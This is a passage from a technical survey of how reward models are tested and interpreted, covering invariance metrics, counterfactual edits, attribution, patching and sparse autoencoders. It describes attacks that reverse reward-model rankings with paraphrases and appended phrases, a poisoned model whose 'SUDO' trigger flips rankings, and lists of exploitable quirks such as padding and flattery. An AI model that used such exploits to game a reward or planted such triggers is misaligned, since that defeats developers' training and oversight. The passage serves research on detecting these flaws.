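Multiplying all the model's scores by ten leaves its rankings unchanged, but at t = 0.5 its profile goes from (0.9, 0.7) to (0.1, 1.0). A fixed threshold therefore can't be used to compare reward models with different scales. Instead, we match the models on invariance by finding the threshold that 90 per cent of construct-preserving edits stay within for each model, and compare R at those thresholds. The rescaled model has R = 0.7 at t = 5, the same R as the original at t = 0.5. This method needs many edits, because with only ten the threshold depends on the one or two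 largest score changes.

Matching makes models comparable, but it doesn't show whether a change of that size matters in use. To find out, we can compare t with the spread of scores among a policy's responses to one prompt. A change of 0.5 can decide a best-of-n selection if the leading responses are 0.2 apart, but rarely will if they are 5 apart. GRPO already divides by this spread, so the spread is the natural unit for GRPO.

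One can also count the preference pairs whose ranking the edit reverses, but that count depends on the original margins too, as Jiang and colleagues' flip rates did.

An S of 0.95 means that one construct-preserving edit in twenty moves the score by more than t, whatever the value of t. If some of those edits raise the score, a policy in training can learn to make them, as with the overrated phrase in the first section. The largest increases are therefore worth reporting along with the rate.

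### Reward models under edits that should not matter

Reward-model studies of this kind have mostly tested invariance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests it statistically, using the model's confidence in the better response, which is σ of the margin. If a typo in the prompt reduces the Mont Blanc pair's margin from 1.2 to 0.8, the confidence drops from 0.77 to 0.69. Accuracy doesn't change, because the ranking is the same.

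For each preference pair, Zang and colleagues compute the drop in confidence, which is the confidence before the perturbation minus the confidence after it. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, each drop is as likely to be negative as positive. So they flip the signs of the drops at random many times and see how often the average drop is as extreme as the real one. They also compute an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A model fails if the average drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a tolerance that the user sets.

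They apply the test to ten kinds of perturbation, covering noisy prompts and restyled responses. With ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, a flawless model would have a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one, so they adjust the results to limit the share of false alarms. They report that the weaknesses the test finds affect the performance of language models aligned with the reward models.

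The effect size measures how consistent a drop is more than how large it is. If every pair loses about 0.02 in confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 2. If one pair in ten loses 0.3 and the rest lose nothing, the effect size is only 0.33. Yet the rare large drop is more likely to reverse a ranking, and a search for high scores is more likely to exploit it.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the worst case instead. It starts from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and tries to reverse the ranking without changing what the responses mean. To paraphrase, the researchers find the words to which the score is most sensitive and have GPT-4o reword them, for up to fifteen rounds. They also append phrases, putting a warning such as "this response may be harmful or misleading" after the better response and an endorsement after the worse one.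 They try up to five such combinations. The table gives the share of initially correct pairs that they managed to reverse, on harmlessness data from Anthropic and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrases | Harmlessness, phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrases | TruthfulQA, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
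| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

A fourth model was trained on deliberately poisoned preference data. Inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed more than 90 per cent of its correct rankings on both datasets, although neither response had changed.

These are rates of success after repeated attempts, so we can't read them as 1 − S. If a single phrase reversed 10 per cent of rankings, and attempts were independent, five attempts would reverse 41 per cent. But reinforcement learning also makes repeated attempts, so the worst case is relevant. The TruthfulQA figures need more caution, because the two Skywork models ranked only 28.4 per cent of those pairs correctly to begin with, and the "wrong" answers are just those that scored as unlike the reference answer on an automatic measure.

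Some of the edits also probably do not preserve the construct, and the study reports no check by human readers. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better. The better response begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice is the same, but if the criterion includes sensitivity to someone who may have a drinking problem, the paraphrase is arguably worse. A response that ends by warning that it may be misleading is also arguably less helpful. Some of the reversals may therefore be justified by a change in quality.

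### Using the edits in training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure reactions to construct-preserving edits while the reward model is still learning. For each preference pair, they edit the chosen response and leave the rejected one alone. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after the edit, they compute

Δ = |m − m′| and F = 1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0.

Since the rejected response is the same in both margins, Δ is |δ| from the previous formulas. F is meant to mark reversals. The pair's sensitivity s is its average Δ plus a multiple of its average F, and its weight in the training loss becomes max(0.1, 1 − s). If removing the bullet points from a chosen response reduces the margin from 1.2 to 0.5, Δ is 0.7 and the pair's weight falls to 0.3. The aim is for the model to learn less from pairs it currently gets right for superficial reasons.

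F also equals 1 if the model ranked the pair wrongly both before and after the edit. The pair then loses weight even though no reversal has taken place and the model has not yet learned to rank it correctly. Also requiring m > 0 would fix this.

The edits follow fixed rules, such as removing headings, repeated sentences or flattery. To check that an edit has kept the content, the researchers require the two versions to share at least 55 per cent of their tokens. For mathematics the threshold is 85 per cent, and all the numbers must also stay. This check judges an edit by its size, so deleting the word "not" would easily pass even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

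Training only for invariance carries the risk that the model becomes less sensitive to everything. RM-Bench's "normal" comparisons, in which the styles match, let us check. Both models learned from the same human preference data, HelpSteer3, with and without the reweighting:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
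| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

Accuracy rose most on the hard comparisons, as we would expect if the models relied less on style. It also rose on the normal ones, so becoming more invariant to style didn't make the models less sensitive to correctness. The benefit was smaller for the larger model and almost vanished on RewardBench 2. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse overall than with standard training (66.4 against 69.0 on RM-Bench).

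Crome, the method of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains on both kinds of edits. A language model identifies the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. Each original and its rewrite form a new preference pair, with the better version as the chosen response, which teaches the reward model to be sensitive to that quality.

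To train for invariance, Crome puts two existing answers under an unrelated question. For example, the two Mont Blanc responses might appear under "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Neither answers that question, so Crome labels the pair a tie, and training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.5, which means a margin of 0. The responses still differ in length, format and tone, so training on the tie teaches the model not to reward those differences. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance. Crome then keeps mainly the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

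A reward model could satisfy every tie label and still have a length bias. Suppose it computes

reward = fit × (accuracy + length),

where fit is 0 for an answer to the wrong question and 1 otherwise. Under an unrelated question both answers score 0, as the label demands. Under the right question, length pays as much as ever. The rewritten pairs would discourage this rule only where the better version isn't also the longer one.

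The reported results give some evidence that trained models can follow such a rule. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent, and by up to 13.2 per cent on its safety section. These gains alone would be weak evidence of robustness, because predictors that use only surface features can guess many of RewardBench's labels. But held-out robustness also improved by two other measures. Crome did better than the baselines on reWordBench, which tests reward models on inputs transformed without changing their meaning, and its advantage in best-of-n selection held as n increased, even though a wider search normally exposes more of a reward model's errors.

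None of these results gives S and R separately for edits sorted by people. This matters for Crome because a language model chose the qualities and made the rewrites, so a reward model trained this way may inherit that model's blind spots. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the checking model recognised only 24.1 per cent of the scope edits and 8.8 per cent of the strength edits as claiming more than the original.

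## Attribution inside the network

The tests so far compare a reward model's input text with its output score. When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can also examine the computation in between. Attribution divides the score from a single run of the network into contributions from words, network components or latent features. Patching is an experiment that replaces an internal activation and measures how much the score changes. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

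### Attribution to words

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The simplest form of attribution computes the gradient of the reward with respect to each embedding, which measures how fast the reward changes as the embedding changes. Colouring the tokens by the size of their gradients gives a saliency map.

Gradients are misleading where the score no longer changes with its inputs. The earlier reward model adds 2 points for a warning, a referral to a doctor, or both. Suppose its score is 2 · min(1, a + b), where a stands for the warning and b for the referral, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). When a response contains both passages, a small change in either one leaves the score the same, so both gradients are 0 even though the passages together add 2 points.

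Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. The share of part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂r(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the path from neither passage to both passages sets a = b = α. Each gradient is 2 until α reaches one half and 0 after that, so each passage gets a share of 1. The shares add up to 2, which equals r(x) − r(x′). This property, called completeness, suits a reward model because the model outputs a single score to divide. If the baseline keeps the prompt and blanks out only the response, any arbitrary constant the model adds for that prompt cancels in the subtraction.

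Even when the shares add up to the full difference in score, a passage's share can differ from the effect of deleting it. Each passage here has a share of 1, but deleting either one alone changes the score by 0. The shares also depend on the baseline, which might be zeros, padding or a neutral sentence. The points along the path from the baseline to the input are blends of embeddings that no text would produce. And if the "84" in the Mont Blanc response has a large share, that shows the number mattered, but not whether the model detects that it is correct or just gives higher scores to precise figures.

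Researchers knew early on that saliency maps could mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular methods produced nearly the same maps after the weights of trained image classifiers were replaced with random ones, so those maps could not have revealed much about what the networks had learned. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency methods to learned reward functions that scored situations in simulated environments, not text. The maps helped to show that these functions often relied on incidental aspects of the environment, but they also often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward.

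### Dividing a score among components

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. If e is the embedding of the last token, and aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the MLP add in layer l, the final vector is

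h = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ).

A scalar reward model ends with a head that computes r = w·h + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Substituting the sum for h gives

r = w·e + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b.

Each term is one component's contribution to the score. For two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one response's contributions from the other's splits the margin by component, and b cancels.

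Most models rescale h before it reaches the head, by a factor that depends on h. The division of the score stays exact for one response if we apply that response's factor to every term, but two responses usually have different factors. *reward-lens*, an open-source library published in April 2026 for examining reward models, leaves the rescaling out of its contributions, so they are not exact shares of the real score.

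### A contribution without an effect

Suppose three components handle correctness, one after another:

- E detects that a response is correct and records this in a direction at right angles to w, so the record itself adds nothing to the score.
- A reads the record and adds 2 points.
- B also reads the record, and adds 2 points only if A has not done so.

| Component | Contribution to the score | Change in score if we remove it |
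|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | −2 |
| A | +2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Removing A leaves the score unchanged because B takes over. Removing E lowers the score by 2 points because it leaves both A and B without input. The contributions correctly account for the score, but anyone who used them to decide which component to repair would pick A, and the repair would have no effect.

The values in the last column come from patching. The library can copy an activation from the run on the worse response into the run on the better one, which tests whether the score depends on the original activation. Copying in the other direction tests whether the better response's activation is enough to raise the worse response's score. The library can also replace the activation with zeros, which removes the component but may leave the network in a state that no real text would cause.

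### Contributions and patching in two reward models

*reward-lens* reports both measurements for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, which each have 32 layers and so 64 attention and MLP components. The contributions come from about 695 RewardBench pairs per model and are concentrated near the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. If we apply w to the vector after each layer, Skywork's margin reaches half its final value only about nine tenths of the way through the network.

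Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, and the comparison with contributions uses a single pair for each quality. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

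These figures would be close to 1 if contributions predicted effects. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention component (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention components in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects.

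Six pair-and-model combinations are very little evidence. Some of the correlations are statistically significant, but the significance test uses the 64 components as the sample, so it does not measure how the result would vary across pairs.

The large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. The first MLP's input carries little more than the words themselves, and the library swaps the MLP's output at every position, not just at the last token. Because the prompt is the same in both runs, the swap mainly replaces information about the better response's words with information about the worse one's. A large effect may therefore show little more than that the score depends on the text. But a clean change of text should move the score by about the margin between the responses. Swapping the first MLP moved it by 30.3 points, while Skywork's average margin on helpfulness pairs is 6.4.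 This pair may have had an unusually large margin, but the score probably moved so far because later layers received embeddings from one response and MLP output from the other, a mixture that never occurs in normal use.

*reward-lens* suggests that effects in late layers are near zero because parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is patched, as B does for A. That can't be true of the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. If we ignore the rescaling, swapping its output at the last token changes the score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. A near-zero effect therefore means that either the last MLP contributes about equally to both responses or the swap misses the last token. The swap can miss it because the library copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the worse response is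 shorter, the better response's last token keeps its own activation, so patching the last MLP can't change the score.

Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from the procedure. Patching many pairs of equal length would avoid the missed token and show how the result varies. The example with E, A and B shows that contributions can differ from effects, but these measurements don't establish how much they differ in real reward models.

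The library's other tests are even weaker. Its probes for biases such as overconfidence use one to three pairs of responses each. Skywork penalised a confident tone and ArmoRM rewarded it, but this was tested on only two pairs.

A further experiment adds a direction for a concept, such as agreement or hedging, to the network's activations and measures the change in score. For all six concepts tested on Skywork, the score rose by 2.8 to 3 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. We would expect this from algebra alone if vectors of equal length were added just before the head, so the experiment adds little information beyond the cosines. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, but both raised the score, so the directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after.

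### Sparse autoencoders

Explaining a score by components is difficult because one MLP can do thousands of unrelated things. Explaining it by the individual entries of h is no easier, since most of them respond to many different properties of a text. Many researchers think that a network represents each property as a direction, with far more properties than its vectors have entries and only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

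It is a small network trained to copy another network's activations through a bottleneck. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each latent feature, or latent for short. In a common version it keeps only the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where c is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. Since only k latents may be active, each direction has to be useful, and many turn out to respond to something recognisable, such as bold text or apologies.

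Writing ε for whatever the copy misses, we have h = ĥ + ε, and the reward becomes

r = b + w·c + Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·ε.

A latent's contribution to the score is its activation times w·dᵢ, the dot product of w with the latent's direction. A latent with an activation of 3 and a w·dᵢ of 0.2 adds 0.6 to the score. The last term, w·ε, has no interpretation, and it can be large even when ε is small if ε points along w. The formula holds at the end of the network. In earlier layers, w·dᵢ captures only what the latent adds directly, and later layers may change its effect completely. *reward-lens* includes code for splitting the score this way but leaves the experiment for future work.

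To label a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do so. The label is a hypothesis about when the latent is active, and by itself doesn't show whether the score depends on that latent.

### A reward model built from latents

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, get rid of the unexplained term by computing the reward from the latents alone. Their model, SARM, stops halfway through a Llama-3 model, passes the last token's vector through the encoder and adds up the latents:

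r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ.

Contributions are therefore exact, and the restriction needn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model. It scored 68.4 when a random encoder replaced the trained one.

The latents' labels are less certain than the calculation of how much each latent contributes to the score. GPT-4o labelled each latent from texts that activate it. It described one latent with a positive weight as covering communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the three sample texts only invites further questions. When an explanation of a score cites "ethical considerations", the reward model might be rewarding a polite closing line.

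Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the latent most closely associated with safe responses, multiplying its weight by a constant and scoring RewardBench 2 again. In their plots, scores rose for the right responses to safety prompts and barely moved elsewhere. Some of this was guaranteed, because changing a latent's weight changes the score wherever the latent is active and nowhere else. The intervention therefore shows only where the latent was active, which is a correlation between the latent and a kind of response.

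### Using latents to select training data

Latents can also help developers find the preference pairs that teach a reward model about safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, and then a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, of which 64 can be active at once. For each latent they compared its total activation on chosen responses, H⁺, with its total on rejected ones, H⁻:

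s = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme values. This measures a correlation with the preference labels, not with the reward. GPT-4o then rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and 32 survived.

To test the selection, the researchers used these latents to find the pairs in which the chosen response looked safest compared with the rejected one. They reversed the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they also reversed random pairs and pairs with large reward margins. These are the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on two sections of RewardBench after 5 per cent of the labels had been reversed:

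| Pairs reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest margins | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Selected by latents | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Selecting pairs by latents damaged safety most and left chat intact. In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores. Removing 4 per cent of the pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. That is about 14 more correct answers on the section's 740 pairs, so the benefit is less certain than the damage in the first test.

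Both tests intervene on the training data, not on the latents. They show that the latents can pick out pairs that matter for learning about safety, but not that the original reward model uses those latents to compute its scores. A good classifier of safety topics, with no access to the reward model, might have selected much the same pairs.

### Switching latents off

Researchers can test whether a score depends on a latent by setting the latent to zero and running the rest of the network. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post by Logan Riggs on the forum LessWrong, does this for a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on hh-rlhf. Testing all of the roughly 32,000 latents in a layer one at a time would be slow, so Riggs estimated every latent's effect with integrated gradients, then set only the 300 with the largest estimates to zero to measure their actual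 effects.

One latent activated on "I don't know". Switching it off raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the score of the alternative response, where the latent was inactive. Other latents revealed ways to game the model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong. The model also penalized web addresses so heavily that it scored made-up ones below an irrelevant fact about Paris. The preference data may be the cause, since a reader found that "https" links appeared only in the rejected response in 940 training pairs and only in the chosen one in 199.

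Switching off the latents usually closed only part of the gap in score. Even removing the top five latents for parts of web addresses did not offset the penalty, so other parts of the network must cause some of it. Riggs also reports latents for film titles and famous names that he could not use to manipulate the score. He drew his examples from the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins and tested short prompts, so the findings may not apply to ordinary responses.

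Another reader asked whether reading high-scoring responses and testing edits by hand would have uncovered the same quirks. Riggs answered that latents can also show when an edit has changed something else that affects the reward, such as the punctuation. That would help with the problem of off-target changes in counterfactual pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested an intervention, SteerRM, on a whole benchmark. SteerRM sets ten Markdown latents to zero and passes the decoder's output on to the next layer. To find these latents, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses, each with and without Markdown, and looked for latents that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions. Most of the candidates were in the first few layers.

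The intervention raised accuracy by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, but lowered it by an average of 5.1 points on the easy ones. We would expect this if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. Accuracy also fell by an average of 1.0 point when the styles matched, so the intervention removed a little useful information too.

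Of the studies of latents described here, this one gives the strongest evidence that scores depend on particular latents, but the intervention changes more than the ten latents. It replaces the original activations with the decoder's reconstruction, which contains errors. In the layers used, this replacement moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with no latents switched off. Measuring accuracy with the reconstruction alone would separate the effect of switching off the latents from the effect of the errors.

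Sun and colleagues also compared SteerRM with subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. On a Skywork model, the subtraction raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent but cut it on easy ones from 88.9 to 20.8 per cent. They conclude that directions found without a sparse autoencoder mix formatting with content. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler method subtracts the same vector from both responses. In a linear network that would leave the margin unchanged, so the large swings must come from how later layers process the shifted activations. Removing only the part of each activation that lies along the Markdown direction would be a better test.

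Switching off the same latents can have different effects in different reward models. Sun and colleagues took the latents they had found in Skywork and switched them off in Tulu, a reward model built on the same language model. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent, and overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. Switching off Tulu's own latents had much milder effects.

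The Markdown latents are in early layers, so switching them off is rather like deleting the Markdown from the text. As with patching an early MLP, this shows that the score depends on formatting information, but not how later layers turn that information into a preference.

### Decoded properties and named heads

A probe can find a property in the vector just before the head even if the score doesn't depend on that property. The score depends only on the vector's component along w, the head's weight vector, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the space has 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a direction u with w·u = 0 perfectly separates polite responses from rude ones. A probe would tell them apart every time, but moving a response's vector along u from one side to the other would not change its reward.

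In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MRMBench, from probes of this kind. They freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on that vector for each of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The accuracies can mislead even as measures of what a vector contains. On the easier version of the complexity task, five reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent, probably because about 91 per cent of the test responses share a label and the five classifiers gave that label every time.

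The benchmark also includes a method for finding which properties a reward model relies on. It groups the vectors of labelled responses into clusters for each property, and treats a shorter distance from a new response to the cluster centres as a sign of greater reliance. But the calculation doesn't use w, so two reward models with the same vectors and different heads would get identical results, even if one rewarded politeness and the other ignored it.

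The distances may still be useful for filtering responses during training. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning and discarded responses that were far from every centre. The resulting model won 62.5 per cent of comparisons against the starting model, against about 57 per cent with ordinary training and 54 per cent when they discarded responses at random. A long distance probably means that the response is unfamiliar and its reward less reliable.

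Multi-objective reward models have a named head for each quality they score. ArmoRM has 19, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity, and a second network that weights them according to the prompt. The names may not remove the need for probes, because heads with different names can measure nearly the same thing. For example, if one head uses only the first entry of a vector and another uses only the second, their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. But if the two entries rise and fall together across responses, so do the two scores.

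The weight vectors of ArmoRM's heads are nearly orthogonal, yet the helpfulness and correctness heads rank responses from hh-rlhf almost identically. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scores the more helpful response higher at least as often as the helpfulness head does. A high score from the safety head may therefore reflect general quality as much as safety.

ArmoRM's head weights depend on the prompt, and a head whose weight is close to zero hardly affects the reward, even if it measures its quality well. *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 heads as ArmoRM's w, so the contributions it computes may not match the model's actual score.

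Generative reward models have no head that turns h into a reward, so the linear division doesn't carry over directly. When a model compares two responses, researchers could instead divide up the difference between its scores for the two verdict tokens, but any reasoning the model writes first would contribute to that difference and need its own analysis. All these methods also require access to the weights. As *reward-lens* notes, they can't be used on the proprietary reward models that leading companies use in training, so outside researchers can test only models with released weights.

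## Finding features that nobody listed

Regression and counterfactual tests cover only the features that somebody thought of. *SEAL* used a list of 19 features and *JudgeProfile* a list of 87. A reward model that gave higher scores to text with extra spaces between words could pass every test on lists like these. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list, but they need the network's weights, and somebody still has to work out what each latent stands for. Several groups now give language models a sample of responses, often with their scores, and have them suggest features.

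### Proposing and confirming

We propose a feature by looking at some responses and guessing what the high-scoring ones have in common. We then add or remove that feature in other responses and check whether the score changes as predicted. These responses must be new because the guess was fitted to the old ones. If the five best of ten responses all happen to mention a month, those ten responses will support the idea that mentioning a month raises the score.

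Testing many features makes false positives likely. Suppose a search proposes 95 features, none of which affects the score, and we test each at the usual 5 per cent level. About five will look significant (95 × 0.05 = 4.75). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹⁵, or about 99 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0005. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but many real features with small effects will fail too. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

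p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · 0.05,

and accepts the first k features. For independent tests, this limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features to 5 per cent. Repeating the test on new data also helps, since only about 0.24 of the 4.75 false positives would pass again.

These corrections deal only with chance. If the language model that adds a feature also tidies the prose every time, the score will rise on new data too, and a larger sample will only make the p-value smaller.

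### RewardExplainer

He and colleagues use the results of such edits to train a language model, the explainer, to propose better features. The reward model under study stays fixed. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations of why the reward model scored one response above another, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. For each new pair, the explainer writes several candidates. Each describes a concrete behaviour that should be more evident in the higher-scoring response, and a language model discards those for which this isn't so.
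3. GPT-5.4-mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. A candidate passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer then trains with DPO, with the passing candidates as the chosen response and an equal number of failing ones as the rejected response.

In one example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. RM-Mistral-7B gives 4.81 to a response that works step by step to the answer 24, and 2.39 to one that only states 4. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the reward model favors step-by-step solutions. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. Correctness can't explain the preference, because both answers are wrong. Length could partly explain it,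 since removing the steps probably made the response much shorter.

He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 pairs it had not seen, with three explanations for each. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both edits when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, compared with GPT-4o and with the fixed attributes of the contrastive method:

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
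|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05 | 35.57 | 32.33 | 48.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.10 | 35.00 | 27.14 | 41.43 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22 | 38.11 | 37.96 | 42.86 |

For all three reward models, training on the results of edits made the explainer better than GPT-4o, its original teacher. The gain was smallest for RM-Mistral, but it appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds (42.9, 44.5 and 44.1 per cent).

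Even for FsfairX, the best case, slightly more than half of the explanations fail at least one of the two tests. Adding the behaviour worked for 65.33 per cent of explanations and removing it worked for 58.55 per cent, so 27 per cent passed only one test and about 25 per cent passed neither. Some of those that passed only one may still be right, since removing a behaviour has no effect when something else in the response earns the same points. But if a reader hasn't run the edits, the odds that a given explanation would pass both tests are roughly even.

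An explanation can pass both tests by chance. If irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of useless explanations would pass. The fixed attributes passed slightly less often than that, so the evaluation is probably stricter than a check of direction alone, perhaps because an explanation also fails when the behaviour doesn't distinguish the two responses. Still, two edits to one pair are weak evidence, so a developer who plans to act on an explanation should test it on other pairs.

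An explanation can also correctly predict which response the reward model scored higher but give the wrong reason. He et al. tested such predictions. For FsfairX, the fixed attributes predicted the higher-scored response 74 per cent of the time, although only 21 per cent of those attributes passed both edits.

To look for general habits, the researchers collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, filtered them by the edits and grouped the rest. They identified six behaviours that might raise scores without improving the response:

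- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

A list written in advance could easily have missed the last one. In their illustration, a response about a model's expected accuracy adds that it has "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. However, the explainer's training data included two collections chosen to cover reward hacking, so finding a familiar behaviour like padding doesn't show that the method would have found it without them. He and his colleagues also retrained the reward models to resist these behaviours.

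### UNMASK and the labels of RewardBench 2

Researchers can run a similar search for features that predict preference labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have GPT-4o read examples without their labels and write each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false. A feature might be "the response has more than five list items". The code gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute to run on thousands of examples.

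They then divide the labelled data in two. On the first part, they test whether each feature is associated with a label, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They keep a feature if the association is significant in both parts, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in each. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association.

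Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on each of the six domains of RewardBench 2. They describe some of the results as known reward-model biases, but the search did not involve a reward model. The results are about the benchmark's labels, and a reward model may or may not use the same features.

The strongest association was in Safety, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so practically every example with the feature had the same label. If there were no counterexamples, the raw odds ratio would be infinite, so the exact figure probably depends on how the calculation handles an empty cell. The association isn't necessarily a shortcut, since many responses in Safety are right because they decline, and refusals often include an apology.

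In Focus, nine of the ten strongest features concerned form, such as length and formatting, and most were associated with the wrong responses. Length also predicted the labels in Ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0. Markdown headers predicted them in Factuality, and a teacher-like opening did in Math. These features may be among those that Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictor used.

In precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidates was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the labels may be unrelated to surface form, or related in a way their code can't express. The domain also has only 160 prompts, so a weak association would be hard to detect. Because the instruction changes from prompt to prompt, we would not expect a single pattern to mark the right responses in all of them.

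Their experiments with text classifiers show why the label results need a further test. In data on whether one sentence follows from another, the search selected ten features that predicted the labels. The researchers then removed each feature from a sample of texts without changing the correct label. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the features, but RoBERTa's on only six. The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no significant effect on either model, though it was tested on only 27 edited texts.

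For film reviews, none of the 13 features tested on BERT had an effect. All of them were lists of words such as "superb" or "stupid". The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words. BERT may therefore respond to such words even though the tests found no effect.

### Searching in rounds

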